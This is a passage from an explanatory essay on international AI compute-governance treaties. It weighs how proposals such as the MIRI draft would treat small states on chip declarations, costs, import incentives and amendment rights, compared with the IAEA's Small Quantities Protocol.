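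A national or regional limit on training hardware also does not restrict models that are already trained. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) warns that capable models are moving onto local devices, which weakens oversight that relies on a few large data centres. A state with no AI chips to declare could still run such a model.

### Access, cost and a say in the rules

Researchers wrote the drafts, and no government with few chips has yet had to accept or refuse the terms. But access to AI is already a diplomatic issue. In December 2024 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council that a world of AI "haves and have-nots" would be permanently unstable, according to ICT4Peace. He was speaking for the United Nations rather than for states that lack AI, and he was not discussing inspections, but his warning suggests one likely objection to an agreement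 that froze the present distribution of chips.

States with little compute also have less influence over AI. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a country can regulate AI through data centres on its territory only if it has some. A government asked to declare 20 chips could reasonably ask that monitoring come with a way to get more.

Some proposals offer that exchange. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes an arrangement in which countries could import advanced chips only if they had certified AI regulation. Under the MIRI draft, chip sales between members would be approved by default, and sales to anyone else would be refused by default. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes trade and the sharing of benefits as the most promising incentives for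 joining. However, permission to buy a $500,000 cluster is worth little to a poor country that cannot afford one.

Small states would contribute less under the MIRI draft than they do under the IAEA's system. Only members of the draft's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would pay for the regular budget. The IAEA charges even its poorest members a small share and bills non-members for inspections. A small state would still have to pay the domestic costs of finding its chips, keeping a list of them and receiving visitors.

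MIRI's draft gives small states much less say over changes than the SQP does. An SQP state can refuse any change to its protocol, whereas the draft's amendments take effect when the Executive Council agrees, and other members can only make recommendations, which the council may ignore. This would avoid the long delays that the need for each state's consent caused under the SQP, but small states would have to trust two large powers not to misuse the arrangement. The draft is more equal than the NPT in one respect, because its ban on large training runs would also bind the United States and China.

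A fixed schedule for lowering the limits would reduce the need for that trust, since small states would know the terms before they signed. A rule that the council could tighten limits only if it did so equally for all members would also reduce it. Linking chip imports to a current declaration would give governments a reason to keep their reports up to date. Most states with the original SQP text had no such reason for nearly twenty years.
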